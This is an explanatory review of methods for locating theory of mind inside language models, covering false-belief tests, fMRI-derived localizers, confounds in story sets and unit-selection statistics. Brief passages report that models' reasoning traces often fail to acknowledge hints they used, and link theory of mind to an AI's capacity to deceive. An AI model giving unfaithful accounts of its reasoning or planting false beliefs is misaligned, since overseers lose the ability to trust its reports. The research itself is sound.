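# Locating theory of mind inside large language models: methods and what their results establish

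## What it means to locate theory of mind in a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and knowledge, and to predict behaviour from them. Psychologists often test it with a short story like this one. Nadia puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Tom moves the keys to a coat pocket. When Nadia comes home, where will she look for them? The answer is the drawer, because she did not see Tom move them. Anyone who says "the pocket" has reported where the keys are, not where Nadia believes they are.

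A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, will usually answer "the drawer" as well. It computes its answer through arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. Several research groups have tried to find which parts of that arithmetic produce the answer when a question is about what somebody believes. Their findings conflict, partly because the groups mean different things when they call an ability "located".

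### The ability and the test

The story of the keys is a false-belief task, in which a character holds an outdated or mistaken belief and the respondent must say what that character thinks or will do. Wimmer and Perner published the original in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi is at the playground when his mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

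The belief has to be false for the test to be informative. If Nadia had stood in the hall and watched Tom, the right answer would be the pocket, and a reader could give it by tracking the keys and ignoring her. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) generalizes this point with two requirements. The character's mental state must differ from the respondent's own, and the right answer must not be reachable by a simpler process than mental-state reasoning. A false-belief story meets the first requirement by design, but the second is much harder to guarantee with language models because such stories circulate online with their answers.

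Belief is also only one component of the ability. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, found 220 tests across 830 studies and sorted what they measure into seven categories, which several benchmarks for language models now use. All seven turn up if the story runs on a little:

- Nadia has a belief, that the keys are in the drawer.
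- She lacks a piece of knowledge, that Tom moved them.
- She lacks it because of her percepts: the move happened out of her sight.
- She wants to drive to work, which is a desire.
- She plans to leave at eight, which is an intention.
- The empty drawer annoys her, which is an emotion.
- Tom says "you're always so organised", and she has to work out that he is teasing, which is non-literal communication.

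Mental states can also be about other mental states. Tom's belief about what Nadia thinks is a second-order belief, while the keys story above requires only first-order beliefs. Most work on locating theory of mind concerns beliefs, so even a clear result would cover only part of theory of mind.

### How well models do

Recent models rarely fail the classic false-belief stories. Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini all scored 100% on first-order stories when de Haan and colleagues tested them, though on only three stories. On two kinds of altered story, the same models scored zero, except that GPT-5 scored 50% on one kind. In one of these, a flower lies in plain view, so the character who comes home has no false belief to act on. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max averaged above 80%, and most models scored close to the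 maximum on emotion, desire and non-literal language. On percepts, however, the median was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same model can also score very differently on different benchmarks. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-5.6-Luna at 85.1% on BigToM and 49.7% on SimpleToM, where chance is 50%.

Acting on what somebody else knows is harder for most models than answering questions about it. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models each choose a word from a list of four and try to match without communicating. In one condition, the first player knew the second player's profession but the second did not know the first's, so both should have chosen the word that fit the second player. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time. Most of the others, nearly all of them open models with 1 to 31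 billion parameters, did it in 20–30% of games. They failed mainly because the informed player chose as if its partner had the same information.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker gap between answering and acting in a simulated household. None of seven frontier models completed any hard task in all three runs, though they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about each other's knowledge. The zero should be discounted somewhat, because the program that wrote the hard tasks worked from examples, 90% of which similar models had already failed. The gap also reversed for Gemini-Pro on the standard tasks, where it scored 39.2% at acting and 27.5% at answering.

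Studies of location need access to a model's internals, which restricts them to open-weight models, whose developers publish the stored numbers. Many of these are small, and small models are much less reliable. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 of them on 192 passages that break off before the final word ("John thinks the book is in the ..."). In half the passages John saw the move and in half he did not. The measure was the log odds,

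$$\log p(\text{original place}) - \log p(\text{new place}),$$

which should be positive when John missed the move and negative when he saw it. Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) shifted reliably with what John had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%, with guessing at 50%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%. A tenfold increase in size went with about eight more percentage points. The test left out closed frontier models and, in its main form, gave the models no room to reason before answering, so it probably understates what the larger ones can do. Still, a search for theory-of-mind machinery inside a model that scores 56% may be a search for something the model does not have.

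### Why look inside

Test scores cannot show how a model arrives at its answer. A model might answer "the drawer" because it uses a general procedure that tracks who saw which event, or because it always names the place where the owner last put the object, regardless of what happened afterwards or who was watching. Both methods give the same answer on the standard story. New variants of the story can expose a shortcut, but only if the test's author has thought of that shortcut.

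A model's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of how it reached its answer either. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but only a minority of their reasoning traces acknowledged them.

Some failures are just as hard to interpret from a model's answers alone. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B identified a character's mental state in 99.4% of cases but predicted the resulting behaviour in only 28.9%. The questions had two options, so the model did worse than chance, and its errors must follow some pattern. When the prompt included a reminder of the mental state, the model predicted the behaviour correctly in 63.2% of cases.

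Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but fail to use it unprompted, or it may represent the belief without connecting that representation to its choice of action. The effect of the reminder favours the second explanation, although Saxena and colleagues caution that such a recovery does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. Testing the third explanation requires finding the representation inside the model and tracing whether it affects the choice of action.

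Locating theory of mind also has practical uses. A developer who wants to monitor when a model represents what a user does not know, or to weaken that ability, has to know which internal values to read or which stored numbers to change. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, connect theory of mind to deception because an agent must be able to conceive of somebody having a false belief to plant one on purpose.

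### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The transformer then turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Finally, it converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. For the story of the keys, the test is whether "drawer" gets a higher probability than "pocket".

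Each layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at the final "the" in "Nadia will look in the" can take in something about the drawer. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what was already there. If $x_l$ is the vector at some position on entering layer $l$, then

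$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $m_l$ that of the feed-forward network. The running total is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, which means that a later layer can pick up information that an earlier one wrote.

Weights are the stored numbers that a model learns in training, and they stay the same whatever text it processes. Activations are the values that the model computes afresh for each text. A unit is one coordinate of the vector that a layer outputs. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the model has 131,072 units. It also has 1,024 attention heads and about eight billion weights. Researchers call any selected subset of units, weights or heads a subnetwork, whether or not the subset could work alone.

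Information can be spread across several units. Suppose two units have the values 3 and 1 when Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer, and 1 and 3 when she thinks they are in the pocket. Suppose also that the length of the story raises or lowers both values by the same amount. Neither unit alone then reliably indicates her belief, but the first value minus the second is always 2 for the drawer and −2 for the pocket. That difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a small set of such directions defines a subspace. A method that examines units one at a time can miss information represented this way.

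### Five claims about location

Van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence about machine cognition into three levels: what a model does, what its activations encode, and whether it uses that information. For theory of mind, they consider evidence on the second and third levels sparse. Claims about location need finer distinctions, because "theory of mind is located here" can mean at least five things. These meanings range from least to most demanding, though a stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. For example, an attention head that carries names from one sentence to another may be necessary for processing Nadia's story but respond just as strongly to a guest list.

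The least demanding claim is *selectivity*, which means that a component responds more to target stimuli than to control stimuli. For example, a unit's activation might average 1.4 over a set of false-belief stories and 0.6 over similar stories with no beliefs in them, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The unit may be reacting to the word "thinks", or to the fact that someone has a belief. If its activation is the same whether Nadia thinks an object is in the drawer or in the pocket, researchers cannot use it to tell which she believes.

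*Decodability* means that a piece of information can be read from a component. Researchers test for it with a probe, a simple classifier that they fit to recorded activations. A typical probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes out high when Nadia believes "drawer" and low when she believes "pocket". The claim has support if the probe is right about stories it was not fitted to, including those where her belief and the facts diverge. A powerful enough probe can learn to solve the task itself, in which case its success says little about the model.

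A probe can also miss information that the model represents. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the example of a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues could read the board from this model with a linear probe only after labelling the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. A character's belief may be represented in layer 12, for example, while no later part of the model uses it and the answer is produced another way.

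Researchers test whether a component is *necessary* by ablating it, which usually means setting its activations to zero or to an average value. The component counts as necessary if performance falls by more than it does after the removal of a matched control. For example, a chosen hundred units pass this test if accuracy on false-belief stories drops from 90% to 60% without them, but only to 88% without a random hundred from the same layers. If performance doesn't drop, the result is ambiguous, since other parts of the model may take over. A related test changes the encoded belief from "drawer" to "pocket" and checks whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the representation can influence the answer, though the model might manage without it. Units can also be necessary without being specific to theory of mind. If the chosen hundred help the model keep two places apart in any text,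 removing them will impair its performance on Nadia's story and also on a set of directions to the station.

A component is *specific* to theory of mind if it matters for theory of mind and matters less, or not at all, for other abilities. The evidence for specificity is that ablating the component ruins the model's false-belief answers but leaves it about as good as before at following objects through a story, at arithmetic and at ordinary language. These comparison tasks have to be about as difficult as the false-belief task, because otherwise the ablation may only have disrupted whichever ability was most fragile. Specificity doesn't show what the component does. It may work out what a character believes, or it may only pass on a result that other parts of the model have computed, and removing it produces the same damage in both cases.

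The most demanding claim is a *working account of the computation*, which describes what each part does and in what order. For the story about the keys, it must identify where the model represents that Nadia was out, where it combines this with the fact that Tom moved the keys, and how the result reaches the final token. An interchange intervention can test such an account. Researchers run the model on a version in which Nadia watches Tom, copy the activations that supposedly encode "Nadia saw the move", and put them into the run on the original story. If the account is right, the model's answer about where Nadia will look should switch from the drawer to the pocket, while its answer about where the keys really are should stay the same. The account must also predict correctly when the wording or plot changes, because success on a single template does not show that the model does the same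 thing in other cases.

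## The stories used to separate mental-state reasoning from everything else

Somebody who reads the story about Nadia's keys has to work out what she believes, but also has to recognise the words, keep track of a drawer and a coat pocket, and remember who went out. To find the parts of a brain or a model that deal with the belief, researchers need a second story that requires everything except reasoning about a belief. A localizer is a fixed set of both kinds of story. Its target stories require the ability of interest, and its control stories should make every other demand to the same degree. Researchers subtract the response to the controls from the response to the targets.

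Suppose the response of a brain region or a unit is a sum of contributions. The subtraction gives

$$R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{control}} = M + \sum_k \left(P_k^{\text{target}} - P_k^{\text{control}}\right),$$

where $M$ is the contribution of mental-state reasoning and each $P_k$ is that of another process, such as attention or memory for places. The method is safe only if every bracket is close to zero, and most disputes about localizers are about one bracket or another. Whatever both stories demand equally drops out, even if mental-state reasoning depends on it.

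### False beliefs and false photographs

Localizers come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in small blocks of brain tissue. *Why and how to study Theory of Mind with fMRI* (Saxe, 2006) describes how to study reasoning about beliefs with this method by taking hypotheses from developmental psychology, using short written stories, and analysing brain regions defined by what they respond to. Because the stories are text, other researchers could later give them to language models almost unchanged.

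Early imaging studies compared stories about false beliefs with stories about true ones. The temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), an area on each side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded strongly to both, and some researchers concluded that it was not selective for theory of mind. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, argued that a region that attributes beliefs should respond to both kinds of story, because readers attribute beliefs to characters whether the beliefs are true or false. They argued that the control stories should instead have a similar logical structure but no minds in them.

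In the first experiment, 25 adults read stories of about 36 words. The target stories involved a false belief, and the controls required an inference about a hidden physical process. In one control, a pot of water stays on low heat all night and is empty by morning. Part of the TPJ responded more to the belief stories in 22 of the 25 people. It also responded more to stories about ordinary human actions than to descriptions of objects, though nobody in the action stories held a false belief.

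The empty-pot story is an incomplete control because nothing in it represents the world wrongly. Developmental psychologists had the same problem when testing children, and Zaitchik solved it in 1990 with false photographs. In one such story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film is developing. The photograph still shows the apple on the branch. As with Nadia's keys, the right answer is where the object used to be, but the story doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

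Saxe and Kanwisher's second experiment compared stories about false beliefs with stories about false photographs. Seven people had also taken part in the first experiment, which located the relevant part of the TPJ in each of them. In that region, the signal rose by 1.6% for false beliefs and 0.7% for false photographs. Fourteen people also read about what characters wanted and what people looked like. The TPJ responded more to the desires than to the physical descriptions, and no more to descriptions of people than to descriptions of objects. The presence of a person therefore does not by itself explain the result.

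A dozen stories of each kind is a small sample, and one or two odd stories can skew an average. Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2011), in *fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task*, scanned 62 people on 20 belief stories and 20 photograph stories and tested whether the difference held across stories as well as across people. It held across both in the TPJ on each side of the brain and in the other regions usually included in the theory-of-mind network. In six further regions it held across people but not across stories, so a few of the stories may have produced it.

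They also scored every story on 19 features, including length, syntax, the number of people and how much it made readers think about mental states. In the TPJ, the best predictor of activity was whether a story concerned a belief or a photograph, which accounted for 47% of the variation between stories in the right TPJ and 33% in the left. The best predictor in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain, was the number of people in the story (52%), and in the right temporal pole it was the number of words (26%). These figures need some caution because the number of people was closely correlated with story type, and a regression on 40 stories cannot cleanly separate the two.

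### What else the contrast might measure

In Saxe and Kanwisher's second experiment, people took longer to answer questions about photographs (2.8 seconds) than about beliefs (2.6 seconds), which the researchers took as evidence that the belief stories were not simply harder. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, argued that the difficulty of the photograph stories could itself affect the comparison. Such stories place a heavy load on working memory, and activity in the right TPJ falls as that load rises. The photograph stories may therefore reduce activity there, which would produce a difference between belief and photograph stories even if the region had no special role in thinking about minds. This explanation fits the desire stories less well, since they produced a larger response than plain descriptions, which involve no outdated picture. Still,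 the descriptions contained heights and ages to remember, and nobody had matched their memory load to that of the desire stories.

Attention could also explain activity in the right temporo-parietal junction (TPJ). Mitchell pointed out in 2008 that a similar region is active when people redirect their attention in tasks that have nothing to do with other people. Scholz, Triantafyllou, Brown and colleagues replied in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind* that the two functions occupy separate but neighbouring areas. A later meta-analysis nevertheless found an area where the results of attention and false-belief studies overlap, shown in the brain map *Figure 1* (NeuroVault, 2016). Overlap in pooled data is weak evidence that the same tissue serves both functions, because averaging over many brains blurs neighbouring areas.

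Another objection to the photographs is conceptual. A photograph of an apple on a branch is correct about the moment it was taken, whereas Nadia's belief is wrong about the present. A signpost turned the wrong way is a closer match because it is also wrong about the present. When researchers added false signs to the scanner task, the left TPJ responded to them as well, while the right TPJ remained specific to mental states. The left TPJ, which the photograph contrast also picks out, may therefore process conflicting perspectives of any kind.

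In a series of 11 patients with brain lesions, those who had a selective problem with false beliefs also failed a matched false-photograph task, and those who passed the false-belief task passed the photograph task too. Both tasks evidently need something that these injuries can destroy, perhaps the capacity to keep an outdated version of events apart from the current one. A localizer that subtracts responses to photograph stories from responses to belief stories cannot find that capacity, because both kinds of story require it. In a language model, the units that such a localizer selects may likewise leave out components the model needs to answer any false-belief question.

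Spunt and Adolphs (2014) doubted that there is one network to localize. In their view, the network described in reviews is an abstraction from many studies that mostly used different tasks. Cognitive neuroscientists also disagreed about whether to use separate localizers. Friston and colleagues argued in 2006 that a region chosen with one task may behave differently in another, and preferred a single experiment that varies both factors together. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher replied that year in *Divide and conquer* that functional regions sit in slightly different places in different people, so a separate localizer finds them in each person and leaves the main data for an independent test.

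Both arguments apply to language models. Two models trained separately have no units in common, so researchers have to repeat the search in each one. A unit that distinguishes beliefs from photographs in three-sentence stories may do something else in a long dialogue.

### The same stories in a language model

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models on a set of ten belief stories and ten photograph stories that Saxe's laboratory distributes for finding the theory-of-mind network in people. The prompt imitated the instructions that participants get in the scanner. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used the same contrast between belief and photograph stories on a wider range of models, some of which also process images.

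The table shows one story of each kind, both from Dodell-Feder and colleagues. Each story drew a larger response from the right TPJ than any other in its set.

| | Belief story | Photograph story |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | Before a dance, Sarah leaves her high heels under her dress and goes out to the shops. Her sister borrows them and later leaves them under the bed. | A traffic camera catches a black car going through a stoplight. The car then gets a coat of red paint and new licence plates. |
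| Statement to judge | "Sarah gets ready assuming her shoes are under the dress." | "According to the traffic camera, the car is black." |
| Right answer | True | True |
| Length of the original story | 33 words | 29 words |
| People mentioned | Sarah and her sister | None |
| Pronouns for people | "her", three times | None |
| Mental verbs | None in the story, "assuming" in the statement | None |
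| What changes | Where an object is | An object's colour and plates |
| Source of the outdated version | Readers must infer that Sarah has not found out | The text mentions an image |

The stories in this pair differ in many ways besides belief, so a unit could tell them apart by responding to female pronouns, family members or the phrase "according to". Some of these differences average out over ten stories of each kind, but others recur. In the example pair from Cognitive Atlas' *False Belief task*, the statement about a family leaving a baseball game includes the word "believe", and the statement about an old landscape begins "In the painting". Belief stories almost by definition contain people and mental verbs, so adding more stories of the same type will not remove these differences.

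The brain studies had some protection against such confounds. The researchers expected a response in a particular place, and they could check that the same place did not respond to descriptions of people's hair and clothes. Ten belief stories and ten photograph stories don't allow that check. A model also has no TPJ where researchers could expect the response, so they search all of its units, and with so many, some will track almost any regularity in the wording. Results from people can generalise across both participants and stories, but a model counts as only one participant, so results within it can generalise only across stories, and here there are just 20.

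Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader material, such as a localizer with 48 stories about physical or emotional pain and 48 versions of the same stories without the pain. Researchers could run that contrast alongside the false-belief one and keep only the units that both select. This would probably exclude units that respond to the word "photograph". It might also exclude units that respond to people's names, since names would appear in both versions of the pain stories.

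A tighter control would keep the characters and change only what one of them sees, as Trott and colleagues did in their passages about John and the book. The wording then barely differs, but this design faces the same objection as the early imaging studies. A model that tracks beliefs will track John's belief in both versions, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the process that researchers are looking for and leaves the difference between a true belief and a false one.

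### Four larger sets of stories

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt so far to improve the material. They started from stories that had worked in brain imaging, showed GPT-5 five examples at a time and asked it to write similar ones. This produced 100 new items for each of 14 conditions, 1,400 in all, grouped into four suites. Every item ends with a multiple-choice question.

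| Suite | Target stories | Control stories | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent beliefs | False beliefs; desires | False photographs; descriptions of people; descriptions of other things; hidden physical causes | Separate stories |
| Communicative intent | Deceptive remarks; ironic remarks | Literal remarks; meaningless remarks | Separate stories, same question |
| Economic games | What a player believes | What a player ends up with | Same story, different question |
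| Moral intent | Somebody knowingly harms another person | Somebody accidentally comes to harm | Same setting, partly different story |

The latent-beliefs suite's descriptions of people address an obvious weakness of the ten-against-ten set, since a unit that merely detects a person should respond to them too. However, Saxe and Kanwisher's original descriptions kept to physical appearance, while GPT-5 added habits and other traits to the new ones. One item describes a woman who never goes out in the rain without her "favorite outfit", which is a preference and so at least a faint mental state. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider the change harmless because the question asks only about the colour of her raincoat. Answering the question doesn't require the preference, but a model may still represent it when reading the description.

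Pairing helps because it removes differences in subject matter. Let $s_i$ be the effect that the setting and characters of item $i$ have on some unit, and let $\delta$ be the effect of mental-state reasoning. With separate stories, the difference between the average responses is

$$\delta + (\bar{s}_{\text{target}} - \bar{s}_{\text{control}}),$$

apart from noise. If the targets happen to be set in kitchens and the controls in streets, a unit that responds to kitchens looks like a unit for beliefs. When both members of a pair share a setting, $s_i$ cancels within the pair and $\delta$ remains.

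The games come closest to this ideal. In one item, Nora has 20 euros to divide and intends to offer Ben half. A glitch records her offer as 1 euro, and Ben rejects it, which under the rules leaves both with nothing. The target question is what Ben believes (that Nora is trying to cheat him), and the control question is how much money he will have. Because a transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, its activations over the story are identical in both versions, and any difference must come from the question. But this means that comparing the versions cancels out anything the model infers about Ben while processing the story. The questions also differ in wording, since only the first contains "believes".

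The pairs in the moral-intent suite match only loosely, although Tsvilodub and colleagues describe them as exactly paired too. In one target story, Anna has seen cracks in a cliff ledge, believes it is unsafe and urges her friend onto it. In the control, Anna steps onto the ledge herself to take a photo and falls. The friend is in both stories, but the cracks, a posted warning and Anna's belief appear only in the target. The target question is whether the act was permissible or forbidden, and the control question is whether it was a good idea.

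Every item in the communicative-intent suite asks whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, so targets and controls share the same question wording. However, their correct answers differ, since the answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" for targets and never either of these for controls. The activations come from the last token before the answer, just before the model produces one of the four words. A unit that only helps to output "ironic" would therefore be mistaken for one that recognises intentions. The units chosen with this suite lie mostly in the last layers, close to the output, which is consistent with this concern.

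Tsvilodub and colleagues checked the new stories against the old ones. They converted both into vectors with a separate language model, reduced the vectors to two dimensions and looked for clusters. The descriptions of people formed clearly separate groups, the false photographs and the accidental harms separated weakly, and the rest mixed. The check would catch GPT-5's stories drifting from its examples, but it would miss a confound between target and control stories because it does not compare them.

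Nobody has yet scanned people's brains as they read the new stories, so it is unknown whether these stories activate the TPJ as the originals do. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about whether models are organised like brains. The missing scans matter less for claims about the models alone, because even in a set that activated the TPJ, the mental-state stories could differ from the control stories in wording that affects a model but that people ignore.

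### The questions used to measure harm

Testing whether the selected units are necessary for theory of mind requires a second set of stories. This set is usually a public benchmark, and it has its own shortcuts.

ToMi is the most common source of these stories. A rule-based program generates them by picking two characters, an object and some containers, then having somebody move the object while another character is present or absent. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a version with 231 false-belief and 389 true-belief questions. A system that always named the object's present location would get all the true-belief questions right, 63% of the total, without attributing beliefs to anyone. They report separate scores for the two kinds of question, which would reveal this. Tsvilodub and colleagues kept only ToMi's false-belief questions, so a system that always named the object's original location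 would score 100%. If switching off some units lowers a model's score on these questions, the model may have lost the ability to track beliefs or just the ability to recall the first location in the story.

BigToM, another benchmark in the study, rules out some shortcuts. It presents each situation in a true-belief and a false-belief version, and the study counted an answer as correct only if the model got both right. A model that always picks the original state, or always picks the current one, therefore scores zero. A model that relies only on whether somebody leaves before the change could still pass wherever the stories follow that pattern.

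OpenToM puts the moved object in a longer and more natural narrative. Its questions cover whether a character thinks the object has moved, exactly where the character thinks it is, second-order beliefs, and how an observer feels about the move. FANToM instead uses a conversation among several people, where someone who is away for part of it misses what the others say. Jamaa and colleagues used ToMi, OpenToM and FANToM together, which guards against an effect that depends on one style of text. Combining them offers less protection against shortcuts, because the false beliefs in all three datasets arise when somebody misses an event.

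Ullman showed in 2023 that success on such tests could be fragile. In one standard task, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn and believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the character would believe the label. That model is long out of date, but the zero scores that de Haan and colleagues recorded on altered stories in 2026 show that the weakness has not entirely gone. If a model answers by matching a familiar plot, a search for the units behind its answers will find the units that do the matching.

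Contamination can have the same effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that some of their test sets have been public for years and may be in the training data of recent models. Samples of the original localizer stories have been in print even longer, since 2003. Writing new stories with GPT-5 reduces the risk for the localizer but not for the benchmarks. A model that has seen a ToMi story and its answer in training can repeat the answer from memory, and switching off units that support recall would then lower its score just as switching off units that track beliefs would.

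## From activations to a selected set of units

To get from a set of stories to a list of units, researchers run the model on every story and compare the activations they record. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the procedure from brain imaging. Jamaa and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues changed some of the details but kept the outline:

1. Run the model on each target story and each control story separately.
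2. Record the vector that every block outputs at every token.
3. Reduce this record to one number per unit for each story.
4. For each unit, compare the numbers from the target stories with those from the control stories, using Welch's t-test.
5. Rank all the units by the result.
6. Keep the top 1%.

The procedure requires no training, and the model runs only once per story. For a 100-token prompt, Llama-3.1-8B produces about 13 million numbers in step 2, and step 3 reduces them to 131,072, one for each unit.

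Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. For a single unit, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_C}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{s_C^2}{n_C}}},$$

where $\bar{x}_T$ and $\bar{x}_C$ are the unit's average activations over the target and control stories, $s_T$ and $s_C$ are the standard deviations, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of stories. Suppose a unit averages 1.4 over ten belief stories and 0.6 over ten photograph stories. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups, $t$ is 3.6. If it is 2, $t$ is only 0.9, and a gap of that size could easily be luck. With 100 stories of each kind, the same erratic unit would reach 2.8.

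Tsvilodub and colleagues used a paired test when each target story had its own control, as in the economic games. This test compares each story with its control, so variation between games doesn't count as noise.

### Why there is always a top 1%

For Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% is about 1,311 units. If the target and control stories didn't differ in any way that affects the model, every $t$ would be due to chance, yet 5% of the units, about 6,554, would still reach $p < 0.05$, five times as many as the procedure keeps. With ten stories of each kind, the selected units would have $t$ values from about 2.6 to around 6, even though none of them would be responding to a real difference between the two kinds of story.

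The tests are not independent, because the residual stream carries each coordinate's value from one layer to the next. If they were independent, the number of chance findings would fall within about 160 of 6,554 in 19 cases out of 20. With dependent tests, the expected number is still 6,554, but the actual number can be far higher or lower, so researchers cannot just count the units with $p < 0.05$ and subtract 6,554.

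Shuffling the labels gives a better baseline. A researcher randomly labels ten of the 20 stories as belief stories, repeats steps 4 to 6, and does this many times. The activations stay the same, which preserves the dependence between units. If the real labels produce higher t-values than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two kinds of story differ in some way that affects the model.

Researchers can also select units using some of the stories, then test whether those units still respond differently to the two kinds of story in the held-out set. Units selected by chance should show no consistent difference.

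Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) made both checks in a study of grammar, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They ran seven models on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. When they split the pairs in half and selected the top 1% of units on each half, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. They then took only the correct sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the procedure. The overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly what two random selections would share. This rules out the possibility that a few units with unusually large or variable activations rank at the top in any comparison. The same test would be much weaker with the original theory-of-mind stories, since each half would contain only five of each kind.

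Neither check can detect a confound that runs through the whole set, such as the words for pictures in the photograph stories.

A rival contrast can reveal such a confound. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, and selected the units that responded to the change. These overlapped by 13% with the units for grammatical agreement (the match between "keys" and "are", for example). Different types of agreement shared 15–23% of their units with each other, but only 6–8% with other areas of grammar. The researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. However, the 13% overlap with the word-replacement units was larger than the 6–8% overlap with other areas of grammar, so some agreement units probably respond to vocabulary. Phenomena with more stable selections also did not show significantly larger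 drops in accuracy when the researchers switched the units off.

### The last token or the average

The model produces a vector at every token, so step 3 discards most of the recorded information. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token to find language units but averaged over all tokens to find theory of mind units. Jamaa and colleagues also averaged. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the last token before the answer. In one of their stories, Mia moves Tom's keys from a bowl to a drawer while he is out for a run. For chat models, they wrote the start of the model's reply, "Tom will first look for his keys in the", and recorded the activations at the final "the".

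Averaging favours differences that persist across many tokens. Suppose one unit's activation rises by 2 only at the token where Mia moves the keys and Tom's belief becomes false. In a prompt of 100 tokens, this raises the unit's average by 0.02. Another unit's activation may be 0.1 higher throughout any story about people, which raises its average by up to 0.1. The second unit will rank higher unless it is much noisier, even though the first is closer to what the researchers are looking for.

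Using the last token biases the selection differently. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose it because the information needed for the answer should be concentrated there. But the selection can include units that only help to choose the answer word, such as "ironic" in the communicative-intent suite. If the model computes a belief earlier in the story, the last token's vector may not contain it until an attention head copies it there, which would push the selection towards later layers.

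The studies that averaged used ten stories of each kind, while Tsvilodub and colleagues used hundreds. If their results differ, the cause could be the stories, the token position or both.

### Which differences count

A unit's activation can be negative, so "responds more to belief stories" has more than one meaning. Jamaa and colleagues rank units by the signed value of $t$. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take the absolute value of the activations before running the test, a step they attribute to AlKhamissi and colleagues. Tsvilodub and colleagues run the test on the original activations, then take the absolute value of $t$. The table shows which of four invented units each rule would select, assuming that their activations vary little from story to story.

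| Average for belief stories | Average for control stories | Signed $t$ | $t$ on magnitudes | Absolute $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Selected | Selected | Selected |
| −3 | −1 | Not selected | Selected | Selected |
| 1 | 3 | Not selected | Not selected | Selected |
| 2 | −2 | Selected | Not selected | Selected |

Only the absolute value of $t$ picks out all four. This makes sense if the aim is to find every unit that distinguishes the two kinds of story, since a model could mark a belief by lowering a unit's activation as well as by raising it. But the selection also includes units like the third, which are more active for the control stories. Some of these may be units for photographs, so calling the whole set a "theory-of-mind network" would be misleading.

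The sign also matters for the comparison group. Jamaa and colleagues treated the 1% of units with the lowest t-values as those least involved in the task. But the lowest values on a signed scale are strongly negative, so these units are the ones that most consistently had higher activations for photograph stories. Such units could easily matter for a false-belief question, which also involves an outdated version of events. Tsvilodub and colleagues built their comparison group from the units with t-values closest to zero, which is a better match for "least involved".

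### How many units to keep

Keeping a fixed percentage of units makes models of different sizes easier to compare, but it selects the same share whether or not a model can do the task. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the true share of specialised units may not be 1%. A result is more convincing if it holds at several thresholds, as the grammar results did when Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept 0.5% or 5%.

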